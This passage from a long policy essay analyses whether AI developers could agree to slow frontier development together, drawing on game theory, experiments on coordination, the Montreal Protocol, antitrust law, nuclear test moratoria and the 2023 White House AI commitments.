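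Four months is a reasonable estimate of how far Chinese models lag American ones in 2026. The average lag from 2023 was seven months, with a range of 4 to 14, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one index. Its more recent comparison puts the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. This gap is a reasonable guide to the Chinese lag because the leading open-weight model in July, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, was probably also the most capable Chinese model, according to an expert interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

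Other measures give very different results. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run newspaper China Daily, puts the performance gap at about 3 per cent, the smallest on record. A small difference in scores can still represent months of work. In December 2025, DeepSeek's V3.2 was only 5 per cent below OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on Epoch's index, but an earlier OpenAI model had already reached V3.2's score in April.

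The gap may also be wider in the abilities that matter most for safety. When the British and American governments tested models' hacking ability, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent and the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

How long a lead lasts depends on how fast both sides move. Suppose American companies drop to half speed.

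| Speed of Chinese developers | Time to close a four-month lead | Time to close a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 8 months | 14 months |
| 80 per cent of the old speed | 13 months | 23 months |
| Half the old speed | Never | Never |

In the first row, eight months at half speed delay the American frontier by four months, which is the whole lead. Amodei wrote in September that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, and the present lead is only a fraction of that. By his argument, then, American companies can't gain the time he wants by slowing down unless Chinese developers slow down too, by agreement or otherwise.

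Chinese developers might slow down without agreeing to if American companies slowed down first, because they would have less to copy. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that the gap that matters is the one that would exist if American companies slowed down. Part of China's progress comes from American technology, including smuggled chips and distillation (training a model on another model's output). AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents that found increasingly sophisticated uses of such output.

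Tighter controls on chips could have a larger effect. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all access to computing overseas, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The forecast suggests that the lower rows of the table are possible, although releasing models half as often isn't the same as progressing at half speed. Amodei wants both the controls and an agreement on a joint slowdown, but the controls may make the Chinese government less willing to agree.

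Parrack (2026, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*) thinks that measuring the American lead in months understates the American position. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory, with about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, could do research roughly 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. American companies could then give up some of their lead to work on safety and still keep pace with China using a fraction of their computers. Pacing might slow them only a little, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months.

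Parrack's case depends on the export controls holding and on better security. A state that stole a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, could quickly erase much of the lead. Parrack also sees the risk of theft as a reason for pacing, because the time gained could go into protecting the laboratories.

Open-weight developers are harder to bring into an agreement late. If Moonshot joined one next year, it could hold back its next model but not recall Kimi K3, whose weights it posted for anyone to download. Based on Epoch's figures, companies that pace their development can expect abilities like those of their current models to be freely available in about four months. Defences that work against anyone who has a model would then have to replace safeguards that depend on controlling who uses it.

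## Promises that bind only if others join

A developer that commits to pacing before its rivals do takes the risk that they won't follow. A conditional commitment removes that risk, because it takes effect only if enough others make it too. Suppose each of the five developers in the example can sign a promise to pace. The promise binds the signatories once at least four have signed, and a court or regulator then enforces it. The table gives one developer's payoff, assuming that everyone races if fewer than four sign.

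| Other developers that sign | Payoff from signing | Payoff from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 7.5 or more | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 8 by racing, 10 by pacing anyway |

Signing never leaves a developer worse off than refusing. If too few sign, it can still race and gets the same payoff of 5 it would get by refusing. If exactly three others sign, its signature puts the agreement into force.

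The weak point is the top row, where a developer expects at most two others to sign and so gains nothing by signing. This means "nobody signs" is still an equilibrium, and any small cost of signing makes it more stable. If legal work and disclosures cost 0.1 units, or $400 million at the earlier rate of $4 billion a unit, signing is worthwhile only if there is at least a 4 per cent chance that exactly three others will sign. That is still far less than the 71 per cent confidence a developer needs before pacing without any agreement.

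### Refusing, haggling and cheating

With the stag hunt payoffs, if four developers are bound and the fifth refuses to sign, the fifth still does best by pacing. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, it would race and earn 12 while the four signatories earned 7.5 each, so every developer would prefer to be the one that doesn't sign.

Requiring all five signatures removes that temptation, because a refusal cancels the agreement and leaves the refuser with 5. It also gives every developer a veto. If each signs with an independent probability of 90 per cent, the chance of getting all five signatures is 59 per cent, compared with 92 per cent for at least four. A developer that thinks a single holdout can cause most of the danger will insist on five, while one in a hurry to begin will settle for fewer.

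The analysis so far does not cover cheating after signing. If nobody enforces the promise, a signatory to an agreement among all five developers does better by keeping it as long as it thinks each of the others is at least 71 per cent likely to do the same. If only four sign and the fifth races, the figure is 95 per cent. Requiring only four signatories therefore makes the agreement easier to start, but much harder to keep if the fifth developer stays out.

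### Paying the signatories if the agreement fails

The economist Alexander Tabarrok found a cheap way to get rid of the equilibrium in which nobody signs. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) describes a town that needs a dike six feet high to hold back a flood. A resident may stay at home because the others might not turn up, which would waste the work, or because they might build the dike without help. Neither reason applies if the mayor announces that work will begin only if everyone comes. But a resident who expects others to stay at home still has no reason to turn up.

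Under Tabarrok's remedy, people who agree to contribute receive a payment if the scheme fails. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives an example. A public good costs $800 and is worth $100 to each of ten people. An entrepreneur will supply it if all ten pay $80 each, and otherwise will refund everyone who paid and give them an extra $5 each. Someone who expects the scheme to fail gains $5 by signing. Someone who expects the other nine to sign gains $20 by paying $80 for a good worth $100. Signing is better in both cases, so all ten sign and the entrepreneur never pays the $5.

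A government could promise to pay each signatory 0.25 units, or $1 billion, if fewer than all five developers sign. A developer that signs then gets 5.25 units if the agreement fails and 10 if it succeeds, compared with 5 for not signing. The government would pay at most $4 billion, compared with $21 billion for the loss insurance. Unlike the insurance, the offer also works with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, but only on the assumption that something enforces the agreement afterwards.

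The contract fails if one developer really prefers the race. That developer refuses, the other four collect $1 billion each, and all five go on racing. In Tabarrok's own analysis, if the sponsor knows only that people's valuations are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the most profitable contract for a large group needs about half of them to sign, and it succeeds about half the time. A later LessWrong post, *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, argues that such contracts can't raise much money under most realistic conditions, because it is hard to find many people who all value the good above some floor. Five well-known companies are easier to study than a crowd of strangers, but a sponsor would still have to guess their private views on catastrophe.

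### What happens when people try it

*Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017) reported the first laboratory test of refund bonuses. People responded broadly as the theory predicted, with some systematic departures. *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) used a setup closer to a real campaign. Groups of ten had two minutes to pledge 300 experimental dollars towards a project worth about 600 to them in total, and they could see the pledges mount up.

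| Bonus if the campaign failed | Projects funded | Average shortfall in failed campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 86 |
| 20% of all pledges | 60.5% | 29 |
| 20% of pledges made in the first minute | 67.0% | 50 |

The difference between the two kinds of bonus was not statistically significant, but the early bonus cost less. When the bonus instead covered the whole two minutes, people held back until the last few seconds and sometimes misjudged the total. This suggests paying only AI developers that sign by an early date. Even so, a third of the projects failed, although every one was worth more than it cost.

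Those groups had to settle only how much money each person would give, but developers would also have to negotiate what they were promising. *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation* (Schmidt and Ockenfels, 2021) compared three ways of negotiating commitments, using groups of four people with different resources and different stakes in a common project. In one version, each person chose an individual commitment, as countries did in the Paris climate agreement. In another, the group had to agree unanimously on a list of separate contributions. In the third, everyone proposed one minimum for all, and the lowest proposal bound everyone who had chosen to take part.

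| What the groups negotiated | Investment with enforcement | Investment without enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Individual commitments | 45% | 34% |
| A list of separate contributions | 48% | 34% |
| One minimum for all | 83% | 52% |

The percentages are shares of the best investment for the group. The common minimum did well because it is a conditional promise. A person who raises the lowest proposal raises everyone's contribution, and nobody has to give more than their own proposal. Groups negotiating a list of separate contributions agreed only 43 per cent of the time. When Schmidt and Ockenfels made the four people identical, so that equal shares were the obvious answer, the list did as well as the common minimum.

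The common minimum without enforcement worked better than individual commitments with enforcement. Its weakness is that the least willing participant sets the level, so if one AI developer proposed a delay of zero, the delay would be zero for all. This is a reason to start with a smaller group and let any developer that refuses stay outside.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Fear of a catastrophe can sometimes lead people to cooperate without a binding contract. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips for the group at 10 cents each and up to ten more at €1 each. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, the students could exchange nonbinding proposals and pledges.

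When the students knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss, and knowing its exact size made no difference. In the two groups that failed, one person had broken a pledge. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, average purchases fell from about 150 chips to fewer than 80. Sixteen of the 20 groups were then certain to suffer the loss, and the other four had at least an 80 per cent chance of it.

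Cooperation collapsed because uncertainty made a chip worth less to its buyer than it cost. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the group has 149 chips, the last chip costs €1 and saves its buyer €15. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, a chip in that range lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the buyer. Every chip also pays each member 5 cents regardless of the threshold, so the buyer gets back 20 cents for €1, while the ten members together gain €2. The known threshold had made this a coordination game, and uncertainty turned it back into a prisoner's dilemma.

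Even a little uncertainty about the threshold can make cooperation fail. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range of possible thresholds in stages. No groups succeeded when the threshold was between 140 and 160, and four in ten did when it was between 145 and 155. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) found a milder effect in a ten-round game where people could see what others had given so far. The average chance of avoiding catastrophe was 90 per cent with a known threshold and 42 per cent with an uncertain one. With a precise warning halfway through, the second figure was 61 per cent, but the sample was too small to rule out luck. A vaguer warning didn't help.

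No one can say at what level of capability AI becomes catastrophic, even to within a factor of two. On this evidence, shared fear of an unknown threshold won't hold developers back, and they will tend to pledge more restraint than they show. An agreement can instead set a threshold that everyone knows, such as taking effect only once four developers have signed. The fourth signatory then knows that the agreement depends on it. This settles who has to join, but not whether the agreed speed is slow enough.

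### A modest agreement that holds

Negotiators may have to choose between an ambitious agreement that members are tempted to break and a weaker one that they would keep out of self-interest. In *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2015) let groups of five vote on which game to play. In the prisoner's dilemma, full cooperation paid each person 10. In the harder of two tipping games, it paid only 8, but contributing was the better choice for anyone who expected at least three of the other four to contribute, the same threshold as in the running example.

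Groups that chose the tipping game always reached full contributions. In the prisoner's dilemma, contributions fell from 62 per cent in the first round to 5 per cent in the twentieth. Yet half of the 20 groups never voted for the tipping game. The groups that cooperated best in the prisoner's dilemma were the slowest to leave it, because they kept hoping for its payoff of 10. When the tipping game also offered a payoff of 10, every group was playing it by the second vote.

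The votes were public, so when a majority chose the tipping game, everyone also learned that at least three people probably meant to contribute. This may explain part of the success. The result still supports a pact on something developers would do willingly once others did it, even if a stricter pact would be safer in theory.

### The Montreal Protocol

The best-known treaty of this kind is the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, aerosols and foams, would destroy the layer. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and two years later 24 countries and the European Community signed the protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main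 CFCs by the end of the century.

The Montreal Protocol was a conditional commitment. It could take effect only once at least eleven parties had ratified it and those parties accounted for at least two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the ozone-depleting substances it controlled. The consumption threshold prevented small users from bringing it into force without the large ones. Both conditions were met in time for the planned start date, 1 January 1989.

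Members also had to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. Within a year they had to stop importing CFCs from those countries, and later they had to stop exporting CFCs to them and importing products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, from them. Barrett and Dannenberg argue that such limits can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game if a country would lose more from the lost trade than it would gain by free riding.

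In the five-developer example with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, racing earns between 5 and 12, depending on how many rivals pace. Suppose each pacing rival also refuses to trade with a racer, and each refusal costs the racer 1 unit. Racing then earns 8 instead of 12 when four rivals pace, but still earns 5 when none do, because nobody refuses to trade. These payoffs are exactly those of the stag hunt, including the need for three pacing rivals. Trade limits therefore create a good equilibrium without removing the bad one. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019), linking trade to a public good produces at best a coordination game in which players can't rely on reaching the better outcome. The entry condition helped countries reach the better outcome, since none had to begin before the rest.

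The CFC industry came to support international limits before the treaty was signed. DuPont, the largest producer, had opposed regulation and cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when new rules looked unlikely. In September 1986 it endorsed international limits, as did the main American industry group. By then the scientific case was stronger, and American producers expected rules at home that their European competitors might escape. A worldwide limit would bind those competitors too, and it would create a market for substitutes that cost more than CFCs and that DuPont was well placed to make. In March 1988 the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

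Later amendments turned the cut into a full phase-out. They also set up a fund to pay poorer countries' extra costs, after which China and India joined. Every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol by 2009.

It is unclear how much credit the treaty's design deserves. Murdoch and Sandler argued in *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (1997) that countries' early cuts were about what self-interest would have produced anyway. Official American estimates, reproduced in Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), put the benefit to the United States of acting alone at about $1.4 trillion and the cost at about $21 billion. On those figures, the United States, the largest user, belonged in the "pacing only" column because it needed no assurance that others would join.

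But the substitutes depended partly on the treaty, since DuPont had shelved its research because nobody had to buy the results. American self-interest also doesn't explain why countries with much less to lose from skin cancer joined. Cheap substitutes and American interests probably explain most of the early cuts, and the trade limits and the fund probably explain why nearly every country joined.

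AI developers have no equivalent substitute to sell. DuPont could sell something else to the same customers, perhaps at a better margin, but a developer that slows down has only a less capable model to offer. Trade limits have a closer counterpart in AI, since a few countries control the supply of advanced chips and could reserve it for members of an agreement. Those countries would have to offer access to countries that joined, because a chip ban that applies whatever a country does gives it no reason to sign.

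### Voluntary commitments in a model of the AI race

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, added promises to the population model that produced the "dilemma zone". Before racing, two developers can agree to act safely, and the agreement binds them only if both accept it. If one then acts unsafely, its partner or an institution can slow it down. A developer that declines the agreement can race without penalty.

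In the lower part of the dilemma zone, the most successful strategy is to sign, keep the promise, punish a partner that breaks it and race against anyone that refuses to sign. Refusers can't exploit a developer that does this, because it slows down only for other signatories. At higher risks, developers that act safely without any agreement dominate. Below the zone, where speed benefits everyone in the model, the refusers win. Punishing all unsafe conduct would have suppressed them, which is the over-regulation in the paper's title.

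The result depends on effective punishment. When punishing a cheater slows the punisher as much as the cheater, developers that sign with no intention of complying survive in the population. When it slows the punisher less than a third as much, unsafe conduct decreases.

The model may understate the danger that refusers pose. It assumes that a disaster wipes out only the gains of the developer that took the risk, so two refusers racing each other endanger nobody else. If their accident could also ruin the signatories, leaving the refusers alone would no longer be harmless. The model also covers only pairs of developers. In a group of five, if signatories raced whenever anyone refused, a single refuser would cause all the others to race.

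### Safety policies that point the other way

Leading AI companies already publish conditional commitments, but most of these encourage racing. The companies' safety frameworks specify the safeguards a model needs once it reaches a given level of dangerous capability. Several allow the company to relax a safeguard if a rival doesn't have it. The companies revise these frameworks often, so the table gives the version of each.

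| Framework | What a rival does | What the company may then do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | Releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Lower its own requirements | Confirm the facts, announce the change, add no meaningful overall risk and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, February 2025 | Fails to adopt similar protocols | Decline to adopt some of its own | Left open |
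| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, May 2025 | Passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate |

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 has a similar effect through a different mechanism. It counts a model as dangerous only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so Meta's model can stop counting as dangerous once a rival releases an equally capable one.

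Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Earlier versions had committed the company to hold back a model if the required safeguards weren't ready. The new version separated what Anthropic would do regardless of what others did from what it recommended for the whole industry. Time reported that month that the company now promised to delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Otherwise, it promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts.

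There is a reasonable case for such clauses. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, a careful company that refuses to give it prevents little harm and loses customers. The company is more honest if it acknowledges this in its policy than if it adopts a policy it would abandon under pressure.

Clauses that release a developer as soon as any rival races still make cooperation less stable. Joint pacing among the five developers can normally survive one racer, but if the other four have such clauses and use them, a single departure ends the arrangement. At an error rate of 5 per cent and with decisions once a quarter, joint pacing would then last about one year on average instead of 12. A false report about a rival could have the same result. OpenAI's conditions partly guard against this, since a company that must stay more protective than its rival can't lower its safeguards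 to the rival's level.

The same documents could carry promises in the opposite direction. A company might promise to limit training to a stated speed once three of four named rivals have published the same promise. Anthropic's list of industry-wide recommendations comes close to this but doesn't include the number of companies needed for it to take effect. Adding that number would take almost no work to draft, though it would attract lawyers' attention.

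### Whether a joint slowdown would be legal

Competition law exists to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less, and an agreement to develop AI more slowly looks like that kind of agreement. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If competitors agree simply to limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without considering any justification, but they weigh the harms and benefits of shared technical standards.

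A safety motive may not protect an agreement from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument that competition itself was harmful. Regulators have also challenged agreements to hold back technology. The US government sued the main American carmakers in 1969 for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in 2021 for agreeing not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. Those agreements delayed protection for the public, whereas joint pacing would be meant to provide it, but joint pacing would also be an agreement among competitors to hold back technology.

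Even offering to slow down if a rival does can create antitrust problems for an AI developer. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, over an offer with the same conditional form. Its chief executive had used an earnings call to tell its only rival the terms for ending a price war.

European law more readily allows agreements between competitors that serve a good cause. In 1999 the European Commission approved an agreement among washing machine makers to stop producing the least efficient models, partly because of the environmental benefits. The companies still competed in every other way. An agreement among AI developers to withhold models that fail a common safety test would be closer to that case than an agreement to limit the speed of development would be.

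Whether companies need legal protection before they act also depends on the part of the plan. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman welcomed federal standards but saw no need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. That is right for letting in outside evaluators, which each company can do by itself, but much less clearly right for limiting the rate of progress. The greatest legal risk would come from jointly refusing to supply companies that didn't sign, which competition lawyers call a group boycott. Such a refusal helped the Montreal Protocol fill its membership, but states may do this by treaty, while companies that tried it would risk a lawsuit.

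The legal risk applies to joint pacing, the outcome the developers want. If joint pacing adds an expected liability of 1 unit a year, or $4 billion, its payoff drops from 10 to 9 and the threshold belief rises from 0.71 to 0.83. Above 2 units, or $8 billion, pacing stops being an equilibrium. American courts award successful private plaintiffs three times their losses, so a judgment for about $2.7 billion in overcharges would exceed that limit if it were certain to happen.

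Official antitrust clearance is a promising cheap intervention. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to sue over the company's plan. The legal fees are trivial compared with the cost of a training run. In March 2020 the department and the Federal Trade Commission promised answers within seven days for projects responding to the pandemic. The main drawbacks are that the company must describe its plan to officials and accept their conditions. A letter also doesn't stop customers or state governments from suing, and a later administration can change its mind. The Defense Production Act offers firmer protection by giving companies a defence against antitrust claims when they act under a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors and supervises. Congress could also pass a specific exemption.

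Antitrust clearance would remove an obstacle to cooperation, but also a safeguard against collusion. Five companies that are allowed to discuss how fast to develop AI can easily end up discussing prices. They could also agree on the pace that best suits their profits and present it as a safety measure.

If such a pact limits only its signatories, it helps newcomers, which can catch up while the leaders hold back. It protects the leaders if they also obtain rules that newcomers can't afford to meet, or if they control who gets chips. Exempting every developer below a stated level of capability would answer most of the objection that the pact protects incumbents. But the exemption would have to end when a newcomer reached the leaders' level, and the newcomer would then be bound by terms its rivals had written, even if it had never signed the pact.

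## Public statements by rivals

In a coordination game, a public statement can sometimes have the same effect as a conditional agreement, without lawyers, signatures or anyone to enforce it. Suppose both developers in the stag hunt example are racing because each thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the other will pace, which is below the 71 per cent threshold. Now suppose each announces that it will pace from January. If they believe each other, both will pace, and neither will gain by breaking its word, because a developer whose rival paces gets 10 from pacing and 8 from racing.

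Game theorists call such statements cheap talk because they bind no one and making them does not directly change anyone's payoff. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, cheap talk fails even when developers believe it, since a developer that had convinced its rival it would cooperate would get 12 by racing. In the stag hunt, whether cheap talk works depends on whether the developers believe each other, and there is a well-known argument that they shouldn't.

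### Why a rival might not believe a promise

Robert Aumann argued in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990) that a promise to cooperate can convey no information. A developer that has already decided to race gets 8 if its rival paces and 5 if its rival races. A developer that intends to pace gets 10 if its rival paces and 0 if its rival races. Both do better if the rival paces, so both have a reason to promise to pace, and the rival cannot tell from the promise which kind of developer made it. The rival's estimate of the chance that the developer will pace stays at 60 per cent, so it races.

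Joseph Farrell's reply depends on the order of events. In *Cheap Talk* (1996), Farrell and Matthew Rabin accept that Aumann's argument has force but still expect talk to help a good deal. Aumann's speaker decides what to do before speaking. A developer that speaks first and decides afterwards has to consider what it will want to do if its rival believes it. With these payoffs it will want to pace, because its only reason to race was the fear that its rival would.

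A promise can also be informative without being fully reliable. Suppose every developer that intends to pace says so, but only half of those that intend to race lie and say the same. A rival that initially saw a 60 per cent chance that a developer would pace should raise its estimate to 75 per cent after hearing the promise, which is enough for the rival to pace too. The promise would still be just sufficient if 60 per cent of the developers that intend to race lied.

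Reputation could keep the share of liars down. Persuading a rival to pace is worth 3 units to a racer, or $12 billion at the earlier rate of $4 billion a unit. A developer would not make a false promise if it expected to lose more than that in customers, recruits and official goodwill when the truth came out. This works only if others can prove that the promise was broken, and a promise to be "careful" is too vague for that.

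### What talk does in the laboratory

In *Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992), students played a game with two choices. The safe choice earned 800 points whatever the partner did. The risky choice earned 1,000 if both players made it and nothing otherwise, so it was worth making only if a player was at least 80 per cent sure the partner would make it too. In some sessions, players could first announce what they intended to do. The table shows results from the later rounds.

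| Who sent a message | Pairs in which both made the risky choice |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% |
| One player | 53% |
| Both players | 91% |

A message from one player helped only about half the time, perhaps because the sender could not tell whether the partner believed it. When both players sent messages, each stated its own intention and heard the other's.

Talk is more likely to work with these payoffs than with those in the running example. A player who meant to play safe got 800 whatever the partner did, so had nothing to gain by misleading the partner, whereas a racing developer gains 3 units by misleading its rival. Clark, Kay and Sefton compared the two kinds of payoff in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (2001) and found that talk was less effective when players strictly preferred their partners to take the risk, as Aumann had predicted.

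Gary Charness got a more hopeful result in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000), using one-way messages and payoffs of the kind Aumann had in mind. Most pairs reached the better equilibrium when the sender wrote the message before choosing an action, but messages helped much less when the sender chose first. A purely selfish sender has the same reason to lie in either order, so the difference supports Farrell's view of how people think. It also suggests that an AI company's announcement should carry more weight if the company makes it before committing its computers to the next training run.

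Talk can help larger groups too. In *The Effects of Costless Pre-Play Communication*, Blume and Ortmann (2007) had groups of nine play a game where pay depends on the group's lowest effort. Van Huyck and colleagues' students had failed to reach the best equilibrium in this kind of game, but when all nine players could announce their intended effort, play moved quickly towards it.

*It's What You Say, Not What You Pay* (Brandts and Cooper, 2007) compared the effects of communication and financial incentives on employees' effort. The experiment added managers to the four-employee firms from Brandts and Cooper's earlier work. Once effort had collapsed, a manager could raise the bonus rate and, in some sessions, write to the employees. Communication did more to restore effort than higher bonuses. The best messages asked for a specific high effort, pointed out that everyone would gain from it,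 and implied that the employees were well paid.

In all these experiments, players soon learned what the others had done, so a lie lasted only one round and its victims lost a few points. An AI training run takes months and rivals can't see most of it, so a developer deceived by a rival may not get another chance to respond.

### What common knowledge adds

A public statement creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows what was said, knows that the others know it, and so on without end. The heads of AI companies could reassure one another by telephone, but private calls can't easily create common knowledge.

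Two developers with stag hunt payoffs would both like to pace, but they may still race even after each has privately learned the other's payoffs. The first developer might think there is a 40 per cent chance that its rival hasn't learned about the first developer's payoffs and is still racing out of suspicion. That is enough doubt to make the first race too. If somebody clears up that doubt, another doubt, about what the rival believes the first developer believes, can keep them racing.

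A statement made in front of everyone removes all these doubts at once, because each developer can see the other hearing it. In *Rational Ritual* (2001), Michael Chwe uses the same reasoning to explain public ceremonies, where audience members can see one another watching.

A public statement makes it common knowledge that the speaker said something, but Aumann's question of whether the speaker means it remains. Publicity can also undermine cooperation, because a widely reported sign that one company is racing ahead would make pessimism common knowledge just as efficiently.

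### Stopping nuclear tests by announcement

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States and Britain to do the same. It had just finished a series of tests and the Americans were about to begin one, so the offer had little appeal. In August President Eisenhower proposed a one-year halt from 31 October, when treaty talks were to open in Geneva, if the Soviet Union did the same. Both sides hurried through tests before the deadline, and the Soviet Union carried out two more just after it before all three countries stopped.

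The halt in testing lasted nearly three years without a treaty, inspections or penalties, but the promises weakened well before it ended. In December 1959 Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country would not resume unless the Western powers did. France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960 and three more over the next fourteen months.

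At the end of August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It set off more than fifty devices in just over two months, including the largest ever exploded. A series that large takes months to prepare, so the preparations must have begun while the moratorium was still in force. President Kennedy later vowed "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

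It is hard to say which game the two governments had been playing. Perhaps each preferred a joint halt until the Berlin crisis changed the payoffs, or perhaps the Soviet Union had always meant to resume once it had something worth testing. Either way, the promises covered only explosions, which other countries could usually detect, so either side could prepare for new tests unobserved without breaking its promise. An AI company that announced a pause in training could similarly keep buying chips, collecting data and designing the next run, and come out of the pause ahead.

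In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, President Kennedy said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states refrained. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni described what followed in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967). Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and the Soviet Union stopped jamming the Voice of America's broadcasts. It also dropped its objection to United Nations observers in Yemen, and the United States dropped its objection to full status for Hungary's UN delegation. Khrushchev announced a halt in the production of strategic bombers. The two governments agreed on a direct communications link on 20 June. On 5 August they and Britain signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground.

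Etzioni read this as evidence that small unilateral steps, each announced in advance and easy for the other side to reciprocate, can reverse escalating hostility. The sequence of events fits that reading, but Etzioni acknowledged that some of the steps required little sacrifice, since the United States had recently completed a large round of atmospheric tests and didn't need another soon, and the Soviet bombers were probably due to be phased out anyway.

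The treaty also has other explanations. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments eight months earlier, the public objected to radioactive fallout, and Soviet relations with China were worsening. Leaving out underground tests removed the quarrel over inspections that had blocked a wider ban. Marc Trachtenberg, in *A Constructed Peace* (1999), treats the treaty as part of a broader settlement in which West Germany would remain without nuclear weapons. The speech may have affected the treaty's timing more than whether it was reached. Still, the speech had an advantage over the promises of 1958, because each side's next step was small and the other could see it before taking its own.

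### Self-regulation in the chemical industry

Companies have made joint promises under public pressure before. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and American chemical companies feared tighter laws. At the end of the 1980s their trade association introduced Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution and safety that every member had to adopt. In its early years the programme had no outside inspections or explicit penalties.

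King and Lenox (2000) found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that chemical companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join the programme, and that members cut their toxic emissions more slowly than non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) found in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that members' plants released about 16 per cent more air pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside the programme.

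The same two economists got a quite different result for accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimates that Responsible Care reduced the likelihood of accidents at members' plants by about 69 per cent. One explanation is that an explosion damages a company's own factory and reputation, while emissions mostly harm other people. If that's right, AI companies that face no sanctions should be fairly good at keeping promises that also protect themselves, such as stopping a model from breaking out of its test environment. They may be worse at keeping promises to give up speed, which look more like the promises about emissions.

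### The commitments of 2023

Seven AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, and eight more joined in September. Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) lists the main ones: testing products internally and externally before release, guarding against cyberattacks and insider threats, labelling AI-generated content, and sharing information about risks. Officials promised to use every means they had, but Michigan Public (2023) reported that they had no exact plan for holding the companies to account.

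In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the sixteen companies that had signed by then. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. The average for securing model weights was only 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero.

The scores measure public disclosure, so a company that guarded its weights well but said nothing would have scored badly. They are therefore a poor measure of security but a better measure of what rivals can learn, since rivals see only what a company discloses. By these scores, a developer that had heard a promise from one of the sixteen companies could find public evidence for about half of it.

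### From an employees' letter to nine hours in September

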